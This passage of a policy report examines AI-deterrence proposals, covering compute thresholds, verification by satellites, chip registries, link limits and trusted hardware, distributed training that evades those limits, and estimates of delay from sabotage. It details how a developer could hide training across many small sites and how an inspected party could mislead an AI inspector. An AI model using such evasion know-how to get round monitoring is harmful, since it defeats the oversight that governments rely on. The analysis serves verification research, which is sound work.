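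The resulting limit is below the compute used to train several models that already existed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The lower threshold of 10²² FLOP is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it through normal computing. The treaty would let people keep using models trained before it took effect, even those above the limit, and would allow exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

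Scher and colleagues also explain why they would not wait until AI came closer to automating research. A ban on training can prevent a dangerous model from being created. Once a model can do AI research, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would take more invasive inspections. The model could also find more efficient algorithms, making a limit on training less useful.

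That argument counts against Hendrycks's line, which lets states build such models and forbids only putting them fully in charge of research. But it has since become a problem for the treaty too. In 2025 the MIRI team judged that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, so it seemed safe to leave them in use. A year later, by METR's estimate, models like these were probably responsible for most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. A treaty signed now with the same exemption would allow the continued use of systems that can already help their owners look for ways around its limits.

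### How compute thresholds wear out

A fixed compute limit weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer operations. Until recently, a standard estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of about three each year. That estimate is based on data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

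MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It combines estimates of training compute with scores on an index of model capabilities. For each capability level, it identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the compute requirement fell. The median decline across the levels was a factor of 16 per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60. The author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

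The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP at the start and shows how long 16 H100s would need to match it later.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Older estimate, pre-training only | 243 days | 81 days |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 46 days | 3 days |
| 20 times | MIRI, forecast for the next year | 37 days | 2 days |
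| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 12 days | 5 hours |

If training became 20 times more efficient each year, then after one year an unregistered cluster that initially needed two years to train a model could train an equally capable one in about five weeks. The ban would still be set at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would allow much more capable models than intended. After two years, a run at the limit would be equivalent to one of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, close to the size of the largest training runs of 2025.

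Other researchers doubt the high figures but agree about the direction. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, disputed the method but accepted that a factor of three a year is too low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three earlier estimates of a factor of about three or four a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, thinks the requirement falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but it also thinks that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

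Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gains come from better training data rather than new algorithms. This matters because Scher and colleagues at MIRI rely on a ban on certain AI research to keep the thresholds effective, and they expect their research restrictions to limit improvements in data only to some extent. They warn that without a ban, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they want inspectors to check that monitored training runs use only approved methods.

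A standoff without a treaty would have no such ban. The states would have to keep lowering the line as methods improved, and each time a rival would have to accept a limit that put more of its industry at risk.

Developers can also get more out of a trained model by letting it do more work on each question, which is known as inference scaling. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this could derail the use of compute thresholds, because a developer could train a model just below the limit and make up the difference by using more compute to run it.

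Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a project for a MIRI fellowship, tested this against public benchmark results. He found that a developer who used a tenth of the training compute needed roughly 25 times more inference to get the same score. His example from a science benchmark suggests a lower ratio of about 14. In that example, a model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens (the units of text a model produces) to match a model that had ten times the training compute and used about 111,000 tokens. On either figure, a developer can replace training compute with inference but needs much more of it. The substitution also has a limit, because scores stopped rising once a model had used enough tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every level of inference.

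Given these results, running a 10²⁴ FLOP model for longer is unlikely to make it match one trained with a thousand times more compute, though it could still bring substantial gains. *The Inference Gap*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, is more pessimistic and argues that developers can reach frontier-level capabilities by combining training below a threshold with heavy inference. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models of different sizes and found that extra inference helped the smaller one most on the easier benchmarks, while the larger one gained more on the harder ones.

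Ord's other worry has held up better. A model could use a lot of inference to produce careful answers, and its developer could use them to train a better model of the same size, which would produce even better answers. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether companies do this, but he found that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks was falling about 73-fold a year, which makes this cycle cheaper to try. MIRI's separate limit on post-training would restrict the cycle, though the limit would have to fall as methods improved.

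### Whether a red line has to be precise

These difficulties matter less if a threat can work without an exact line. Hendrycks and Khoja think it can. They see spelling out a limit in advance as only one way to shape what a rival expects. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" also work without an exact line.

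Delaney gives the example of NATO's airspace. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

Ambiguity has an advantage against salami slicing. A state that wants to push ahead will go right up to a precise limit, because it knows how far it can safely go. If no step is clearly safe, a cautious government may stay further back. But the same uncertainty could lead a government to fear for its ordinary data centres and fortify them, which the proposal is meant to avoid.

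The incidents in these examples are also easier to detect than automated AI research. A government knows when its power grid has gone down, and radar can pick up a jet that crosses a border, so the only doubt is how serious an incident must be to bring a response. The Chinese analyst in late 2026 would not have known how much AI research had been automated, or how much automation was too much.

Each advance in automated research makes the next one easier, so a vague threat could keep every step small and still fail to prevent the outcome it was meant to stop. Small violations of airspace do not add up in this way. A hundred brief flights leave Russia with no more territory than it had before, so NATO can tolerate them as long as each one stays small.

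Hendrycks and Khoja's last resort is to show where the line is with an early, limited attack. Delaney likewise expects that China would start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time to negotiate before a war. This is a plausible way to begin a negotiation, provided the victim recognises the attack for what it is. But the attack alone would not show what had provoked it. If China had sabotaged a training run at Anthropic in November 2026, the company could not have known whether China objected to its doubled pace, its forecast or the size of its data centres. China would have had to tell the United States which it was, and so state a red line.

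Hendrycks and Khoja accept some of this. They agree that a threshold like "AGI" is too vague to deter anyone, and they want states to keep discussing how they would respond to specific developments. They also say that if a recursion proved too late a red line, better transparency would let states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins.

That brings them close to Abecassis, but they still disagree with him about which comes first. They expect the threat of sabotage to produce transparency, while Abecassis thinks states need a line they can already monitor before they can make a useful threat. The events of 2026 give him some support. METR could estimate Anthropic's pace because the company chose to give it access, and Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence rival governments could read.

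## How rivals could see and verify each other's AI work

A rival government cannot count on the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR, so it has to spy or get the other side to grant it access. Hendrycks and colleagues rely partly on the threat of sabotage to secure that access, an approach that Abecassis called circular in his essay for MIRI.

### The circularity argument

An intelligence recursion would take place inside data centres that look much like any others, so a state needs inspections to identify one run by a rival. The rival will agree to inspections only under the threat of sabotage, but the state cannot threaten the right data centres until it knows where the recursion is.

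Suppose the United States warns China that it will sabotage any recursion it finds, and asks to inspect China's data centres. If China refuses, the United States learns nothing, and it can't punish the refusal without attacking sites that may be harmless. A Chinese laboratory that had started a recursion would gain the most from refusing.

Abecassis describes a way out of this circular problem, in which the United States threatens ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. It would then only need to see that China had refused. He thinks the approach has no precedent, but that states might have no better option short of war.

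Threatening to attack if China refuses inspections would be a dangerous way to get information. China might refuse because a site held ordinary military secrets, and would then be attacked even though it was not building a superintelligence. The attack would also hit the everyday AI services that Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to protect. Since strikes on targets unrelated to AI are at the top of the escalation ladder, the United States would be threatening its most severe response over a refused inspection.

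Defenders of the proposal can reply that states already know something about their rivals' AI work. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone, or in the workplace messaging service Slack, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Delaney also expects China to follow technical developments inside American projects. A state could then base a threat on what its spies had found, and use the threat to get inspections that told it more.

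This weakens the circularity argument but does not refute it. Delaney notes that an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms could still surprise China, and that many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might see the evidence and misread it. Spies are also better at finding a project than at showing that none exists. A government deciding whether it can safely hold back needs to know that its rival has no hidden project, and it cannot learn this from messages stolen from the laboratories it knows about.

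### Security against thieves and openness to rivals

In their research agenda, Barnett and Scher describe a further problem with relying on spies. AI projects need enough security to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing dangerous models, but not so much that rival states can't watch and sabotage the projects. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for both, since their strategy also calls for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from terrorists and criminals.

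Delaney advises people who prefer a standoff to an American race not to pursue security level 5, the highest on RAND's scale. That level means protection against the best efforts of the most capable states. With weaker security, rivals could see more and their cyberattacks would be more likely to work, so they would have less need to use missiles.

A security flaw that lets China read a laboratory's messages may also let it copy the laboratory's models. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Stolen models could help China keep up, as Wildeford and Delaney argued, but the theft would also put a dangerous model in a second country, where others could try to steal it.

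Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could let small groups mount attacks that only great powers could manage before. If a criminal gang with good AI tools could hack as well as a government, no level of security would keep out the gang while letting the government in.

Inspections are a better route, because a laboratory can protect itself well and still admit inspectors on agreed terms. Barnett and Scher suggest starting with agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines, or a joint effort to track where all AI chips are. They think such agreements may have to come early, before states have reason to suspect each other of undetectable projects. But inspections replace only the view of a laboratory's work that weak security gives rivals, not the chance to sabotage it by hacking.

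### Overflights and satellites

Both Hendrycks and colleagues and Barnett and Scher cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory to monitor military activity. It is an imperfect model for the United States and China, because the United States left in 2020 and China never joined. But satellites can do some of this monitoring without the other country's permission.

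Analysts can measure a site's buildings, cooling equipment and power supply from above. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study for MIRI, concludes that the largest data centres take up too much space and use too much electricity for developers to hide them. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. If both used their chips equally well, a training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger more than a year.

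An American analyst could therefore rule out some projects at Horinger without entering the building. But the estimate would not show what the site was computing, and a data centre that runs chatbots can look the same from the air as one that trains new models. Overflights also reveal little about smaller sites. A thousand H100s draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large office complex, and by the arithmetic behind MIRI's limits they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about four months.

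### Declared sites and chip counts

States could help each other find smaller sites by declaring their data centres and the chips inside them, and letting others check the declarations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments might lose the ability to do this. New chips are fairly easy to count, because only a few factories make advanced ones, and those factories depend on a few suppliers of specialised memory and lithography machines. Chips that have already been sold are harder to count, because smuggled chips may leave no records and a state that expected a ban might stockpile chips in advance.

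Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a small number of large data centres, so counting chips is practical for now. But even if a high percentage of chips is counted, the rest might be enough to train a dangerous model, and their number can grow while the counted share stays high. Barnett thinks a wide spread of chips might be impossible to reverse in practice.

Each state also has to convince the others that it has counted its AI chips honestly. Military sites are the hardest case, because a state may keep chips there and refuse to let a rival in. It can hide a cluster at a base without deceiving its own regulators or paying for a network of secret sites.

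Future chips could help by reporting where they are. In one scheme that Rahman describes, a trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If many chips stopped answering at once, that would be a warning. But most chips already in use lack the necessary firmware, and they could stay in use for years.

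Inspectors could visit suspicious sites at short notice. Rahman points to the nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia, whose last arms treaty allowed each side up to 18 a year. At a declared data centre, inspectors can compare the chips with the declaration. Finding an undeclared data centre depends on satellite images, spies or informants.

### Training across many small sites

A developer could also try to avoid detection by dividing a training run among many small sites. Until recently this was impractical because the chips had to exchange huge amounts of data at every step. In a family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes, so an ordinary internet connection is enough.

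Rahman built a simulator to estimate what this would cost under MIRI's draft treaty. In the simulations, each site stays below the treaty's 16-H100 limit for unregistered clusters and has a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and the developer has about two years. The table's last column gives the compute a well-designed single-site run would need to produce an equally good model.

| Target (FLOP) | Unregistered sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent at one site (FLOP) |
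|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the treaty's limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵, estimated for GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

So a small company could afford to break the treaty's limit in secret. Going much further gets expensive, since the cost rises about 120-fold between the second row and the last, while the equivalent compute rises only about threefold. More sites make the averaging less efficient, and each site has too little memory to hold a large model, so the developer has to train a small one for too long. Even the $3.8 billion network would only match a model trained with about as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

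The larger figures are uncertain. Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the largest published run of this kind used less than half the compute that the treaty allows. He also assumes that the developer has enough training data and can operate undetected for two years. However, the methods are still improving.

Rahman found that the treaty's definition made evasion easier than necessary because it measured clusters only by computing power. Fifty older A100 chips have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but about three times the memory, so each site can hold a larger model. To correct this, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory would also need registration. Rahman calculates that this would force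 an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half. MIRI's earlier announcement had said the cost would nearly double.

Rahman then rated the ways of catching such a network.

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low |
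| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

Monitoring internet traffic fails because a site would send less than 40 megabits per second, less than an average American home connection, and could disguise the pattern. Whistleblowers are a better source because thousands of sites need many technicians. But a state can frighten or isolate its own staff, and a foreign reward programme may never reach them. Rahman rates no method above medium against states, the actors MAIM has to deter. He expects a combination of methods to work, with conventional spying filling the gaps.

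Some critics think distributed training will eventually defeat any attempt to govern AI through chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses internet governance scholar Milton Mueller's argument that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that controlling it would mean controlling computing in general. The paper accepts that, if distributed training keeps improving, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Rahman's results suggest that detection would get harder gradually. For now, gaining a clear lead over every rival still takes very large data centres, though developers can already hide the training of models that only match older ones.

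### Limits on the links between chips

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they need to find out what it does. One method measures only how much data passes between groups of chips. Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it, each with its own group of chips and share of the data. After each step, the copies exchange corrections so that they stay identical. Copies that answer users' questions, a use known as inference, do not need to communicate with each other. A limit on traffic between groups should therefore block large training runs without affecting ordinary services.

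Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of corrections comes to 1.34 terabytes. A group of chips sends one set and receives another at each step, so if a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is

2 × 1.34 × 10¹² / 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

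For inference, suppose that each of 72 chips produces 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token. Their traffic is

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

Training needs nearly 200,000 times as much, which leaves plenty of room for a limit between the two.

They tested the idea on two linked machines with two A100 chips each. Training sent between one and three gigabytes per second between the machines, while text generation sent about ten kilobytes. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of one megabyte per second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. They then tried to evade the monitor with DiLoCo, synchronising only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still reached at least 150 megabytes per second and the monitor detected them.

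The proposed limit of one megabyte (eight megabits) per second is also stricter than anything in Rahman's main scenario. In Rahman's simulator, slowing the links between small sites from 100 to 10 megabits per second raised the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from about $31 million to $2.8 billion. Nobody can impose such a limit on every home connection, but inspectors could impose it inside a data centre they know about. The limit would have less effect there if the groups of chips were much larger than Rahman's sites, because a developer could train a useful model within one group.

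An inspector who sees only traffic volumes learns almost nothing about a company's models or customers, which should make the method easier for states to accept. But the prototype ran as software on machines controlled by the inspected party, which could falsify the readings. Loading a model also briefly exceeds the limit, so inspectors would have to allow for that. Some kinds of training consist mostly of inference, including reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether a limit would stop such training.

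Link limits suit MIRI's treaty, which restricts training, better than they suit a red line at an intelligence recursion. In a recursion, thousands of copies of a model would reason, write code and run experiments, and much of this would look like the ordinary work of serving customers. To detect a recursion, an inspector has to know what the chips are working on, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their method cannot tell which model is running.

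### Trusted hardware and repeated calculations

Some chips can report what software they are running. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how inspectors might use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. When a program starts there, the chip computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. The inspector learns which program the chip loaded without seeing the data.

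Companies have commercial reasons to develop this hardware. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use it to assure customers that nobody can read what they send to an AI system, and Gloria Z hopes that inspectors could build on the same products. But Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities in WhatsApp's system, all of which its owner, Meta, fixed before launch. The firm warns that any input missing from the fingerprint can become a way in for attackers.

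The hardware would be much harder to secure under a treaty, because manufacturers designed it mainly to stop software attacks, and a government that wants to cheat has the chips in its own buildings and can take them apart. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot check how the chips were made. Anyone who controls a manufacturer's keys could forge reports from a chip that does not exist. China would have to trust AMD, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies, and the United States would have to trust Huawei.

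Even an honest report covers only one program. The same machine could run another program beside it and say nothing about it. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, that diverts 1% of its capacity. The hidden work would reach the treaty's training limit in

10²⁴ / (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds

which is a little under four months. Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly all of a site's capacity, for example by comparing its reports with the electricity it uses.

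States could check each other's AI work without relying on each other's chips by repeating some of the calculations. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes devices that copy the traffic entering and leaving groups of chips. The data centre commits to a record of its work, and both sides recalculate parts of it, each on hardware it trusts. If the results differ from the record, something is wrong. Installing the devices would not require new chips.

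Cankaya's full paper reduces the work of verification by checking a random sample of records. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of including none of them, so a modest sample will probably expose the fraud. Sampling cannot detect unrecorded work, so Cankaya adds checks on total capacity, physical monitoring and regular wiping of the chips' memory.

A mismatch does not prove cheating either. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, points out that a stray chip error or a fault in the checking software could also cause one. A cheater can therefore blame a malfunction, but treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. This problem is more serious when the response to a violation is sabotage. The parties would need to test the system long enough to know how often it gives false alarms, and agree beforehand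 on what happens after one.

Another objection, from a commenter on LessWrong, is that the scheme monitors only the chips that states enrol, and that if monitoring makes those chips slow or awkward to use, both honest and dishonest developers will move their serious work to other chips. The checks inside data centres can therefore be no more reliable than the chip counts.

Barnett proposes a cruder method as a fallback. If nobody trusts the monitors, states could switch off or disconnect their chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would be easy to verify, but the owners would lose the income from running AI services.

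### AI systems as inspectors

An inspector can't use any of these methods to tell whether a company has started an intelligence recursion. Someone has to read the code and the instructions given to the AI systems, which the company wants to keep secret. A human inspector would remember what they read, but the AI inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would report only whether the facility was complying with its declared limits.

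*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a similar system for another purpose, in which an AI company could check conversations for misuse without being free to read whatever it liked. The company and the party it monitors both sign a plan that lists the permitted questions. An openly available model answers those questions inside trusted hardware, and adding a question requires new signatures from both sides.

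Rival states could sign a similar plan, but they would first need to agree on the questions. If they asked "Is this facility building a destabilising model?", the AI inspector would have to draw the red line that the governments could not. A question such as "Have AI systems made more than half of the changes to the training code this month without human approval?" has a clearer answer, though companies would learn to stay just below half. The system would also have the weaknesses of trusted hardware, and the company being inspected could write code or comments intended to mislead the inspector. The inspector can judge only the material it receives, so a company could show it one project and hide another.

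MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes a study of more than 20 ways to verify limits on AI research, and highlights automated reviews that refer a case to people only when necessary. Other options include international search warrants and whistleblower protection, which needs no new technology. Whistleblowers may help less against a recursion, because a project in which AI systems do the research employs fewer people who could report it. For the same reason, Barnett expects interviews with researchers to lose much of their value once AI can do the work.

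Satellites already watch large sites, and states could start counting chips soon, but link limits and repeated calculations still need testing on real data centres. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, estimates that governments might need about a year to put a set of quick measures in place, and warns that "all bets are off" if an agreement begins during an intelligence explosion. A state that waited for signs of a recursion before asking for inspections would probably have less than a year.

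## How far sabotage could delay a project

Finding a dangerous project helps a state only if it can stop the project or delay it long enough to matter. Those who proposed MAIM and their critics mostly agree that sabotage would delay a project, but their estimates range from days to years. Vladimir Nesov gave the shortest estimate in a comment on LessWrong. The most detailed is in Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research by the end of 2027.

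| Who | Means of disruption | Expected effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | Cyberattacks | Days to weeks, with dozens of campuses to attack | Own judgement |
| Mowshowitz | Cyberattacks and human saboteurs | Even months are doubtful | Own judgement |
| Abecassis | All, including physical strikes | Slower progress but no halt | One historical attack and two tabletop exercises |
| Dean | Cyberattacks | Progress up to 40% slower by late 2027 | A scenario and a poll of ten people |
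| Delaney | All, from cyberattacks to missiles | 60% chance of at least six months' delay, if China expects to be disempowered | Own judgement |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Blocking the supply of chips | Months or years | An assertion without a calculation |

None of these estimates is based on a case in which one state sabotaged another's frontier AI project. Delaney's figure also combines whether China would attack with whether the attacks would work, so it is not an estimate of the attacks' effect alone.

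### Cyberattacks

In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis argues that the delay might be short. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version, so after an attack on the training run they would lose the progress made since that version, plus the time they took to notice. An attack that damages hardware is unlikely to reach all of it. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. A country's AI chips are spread over many sites with different equipment and operators, so Abecassis expects the owners to contain an attack before it spreads far.

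The Stuxnet figure is a share of machines, and turning it into time takes an assumption. Suppose an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a data centre and the developer carried on with the rest. A training run of 100 days would then take

100 / 0.89 ≈ 112 days

A delay of twelve extra days is within Nesov's range. The delay would be longer if the developer had to shut everything down to look for further damage. A single attack on centrifuges is also weak evidence about data centres.

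Mowshowitz was unsure that a well-funded campaign could delay a project even by months, and unsure what a few months would achieve. He also expected the methods to become less effective, because human saboteurs would have fewer openings as AI systems took over more of the work and the checking, and cyberattacks would get harder once companies accepted the cost of defending themselves properly.

Delaney points out that sabotage could make a model less useful as a weapon without slowing its training, an effect that would not be reflected in estimates of delay. If a rival had tampered with a model, or merely said that it had, a government might not dare to use the model for military purposes.

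### Who gains from a contest of cyberattacks

Dean's forecast is the only one that tracks the effect of sabotage over time and in both directions. In the scenario, one fictional company leads AI development in the United States and another leads in China, and each government tries to slow the other country's company. Dean measures success by how much the attacks slow a company's research, so a 40% slowdown means research runs at 60% of the speed it would have had without them.

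A company slowed by a steady 40% loses 0.4 months of progress every month, so it takes 6 / 0.4 = 15 months to lose the six months that Delaney counts as success. The table applies the same calculation to each of Dean's figures, assuming the slowdown stays constant.

| Date in the scenario | Slowdown of the Chinese company | Time to cost it six months | Slowdown of the American company | Time to cost it six months |
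|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2% | 25 years | 1% | 50 years |
| April 2027 | 3% | 17 years | 2% | 25 years |
| August 2027 | 10% | 5 years | 3% | 17 years |
| December 2027 | 40% | 15 months | 5% | 10 years |

In the scenario, American attacks suddenly become effective in late 2027 because American AI gets much better at hacking than Chinese AI. Dean bases this link on a poll at a January 2025 security workshop about how large a hacking advantage the United States would need to gain an extra month's lead within three months by sabotage. The ten participants' combined answer was an AI that could handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as those its rival's AI could handle. The American advantage in the scenario reaches 50 times by December 2027.

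The size of the effect remains uncertain because the estimate comes from ten people guessing about a future cyberwar. But their reasoning is a problem for MAIM whatever the exact number. If the success of cyberattacks depends on having better AI, they work best for the state that is already ahead. MAIM needs the trailing state to be able to hold back the leader, and in Dean's scenario the trailing state has almost no effect. It would have to rely on stealing the leader's models or on physical attacks, which are more likely to start a war.

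### Physical strikes and supply chains

Strikes on data centres in the Gulf provide some evidence about physical damage. After the United States began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit Amazon's cloud data centres there several times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that, early in the campaign, drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it. In May, Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year. Two months after the first strikes, the sites still could not run customers' applications.

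Half a year is about the delay Delaney was looking for, but it applies to the buildings, and customers could move their work. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) reported within days of the attack that Amazon was advising them to switch to its data centres in other regions, so a customer with a copy of its data elsewhere might have lost much less time.

Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that AI projects could move in the same way. The delay from a strike then depends on how much of a country's capacity it removes. If a country has 30 AI campuses of equal size and a rival disables three of them for six months, the country loses a tenth of its capacity for that time, which is equivalent to losing all of it for about 18 days.

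Real campuses vary widely in size. A developer training a frontier model needs a very large number of chips in one place, and few sites are big enough. If a rival hit the largest ones, the developer would have to take over another big site and displace whatever was running there. Delaney thinks computing power is currently centralised enough for such attacks to work. He adds that protecting that computing power would take the United States so much time and money that China might catch up anyway. He mentions a setback of years only when discussing a nuclear attack.

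Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a powerful state could cause a long delay without attacking data centres, because the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that it could block them for "months or years". This is plausible, because so few companies can make the chips. But a blockade would leave installed chips running, so it would do little against a state that already had enough for an intelligence recursion. It would work much better against a project whose data centre was still only planned, which is the stage at which Abecassis would draw the red line.

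### The tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, players act out a crisis as governments and companies. Abecassis reports on two that simulate a race to superintelligence, one of them based on *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The situation was stable in the sense that both sides kept making progress, only more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

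He calls this "a limited sample". The games are also better evidence of how people respond to sabotage than of how much damage it does. The organisers decide how much damage an attack does, either in the rules or during play, so the result reflects what they already believed. In these games the players kept racing after sabotage began, which is a bad sign for a theory in which states hold back because they expect sabotage.

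### Response time and breakout time

Whether a delay is long enough depends on how close the rival is to finishing. For Barnett and Scher, the standoff's main difficulty is that states have to detect and respond to dangerous AI work within a rival's breakout time. If the response is divided into a decision and the disruption itself, their condition becomes

detection + decision + disruption < breakout

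The figures below are invented to show how the condition works. A state responds equally fast to two rivals. The first has chips but no large data centres, and the second already runs frontier models in large data centres and has just put those models in charge of its research.

| Illustrative figures | Rival without large data centres | Rival starting a recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 months | 2 months |
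| Decision | 2 months | 2 months |
| Disruption | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total response time | 5 months | 5 months |
| Breakout time | 12 months | 4 months |
| Margin | 7 months to spare | 1 month too late |

The condition holds only in the first case. If the state first tries two milder measures on the escalation ladder and waits a month after each, its response takes seven months. That still leaves five months to spare against the first rival, but the response is now three months too late against the second.

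A state can also respond faster. If frequent inspections cut detection to two weeks, the total falls to three and a half months and the state can stop the second rival, provided its leaders take no more than two extra weeks to decide. Delaney suggests that governments prepare war plans in case their leaders suddenly decide to halt a rival's project. Barnett and Scher worry that governments are slow and may not have developed any means of disruption by the time they need it, in which case the third stage could take longer than the other two together.

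Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. If it took four months, the state in the example would be too late, but if it took two years, the state would have 19 months to spare. Whether the standoff is stable therefore depends on a duration that nobody can measure in advance.

### When sabotage stops working

The condition concerns only whether a state can act in time. If its attack merely delays the project, it has to attack again before the rival recovers. Barnett and Scher ask whether it could keep doing this. Each attack reveals a method that the victim can then guard against, and defences also improve between attacks, so the state could run out of usable methods. The regime would then become unstable, even if it had worked well at first.

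To continue the first example, suppose the state's attack takes effect in the fifth month, when the rival has seven months of work left. If it costs the rival three months, the rival will finish in month 15 instead of month 12. Now suppose that each later attack is half as effective as the one before. The total delay is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months

The rival finishes by month 18 no matter how many times the state attacks. If the attacks kept their full effect, they could hold the rival back indefinitely, so the stability of the standoff depends heavily on how quickly defences improve. Dean tentatively expects that by about 2028 both sides will be approaching a point where defence has the advantage. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working first, only missiles are left, an outcome that *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable.

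Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project even if nobody attacked, leaving less for research. If it kept fortifying its sites through several rounds of sabotage and refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. The six months in the example would give them time to reach that conclusion. That would be too short to develop superintelligence safely, so the standoff's value would depend on what governments did with the time.

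### Keeping data centres exposed by agreement

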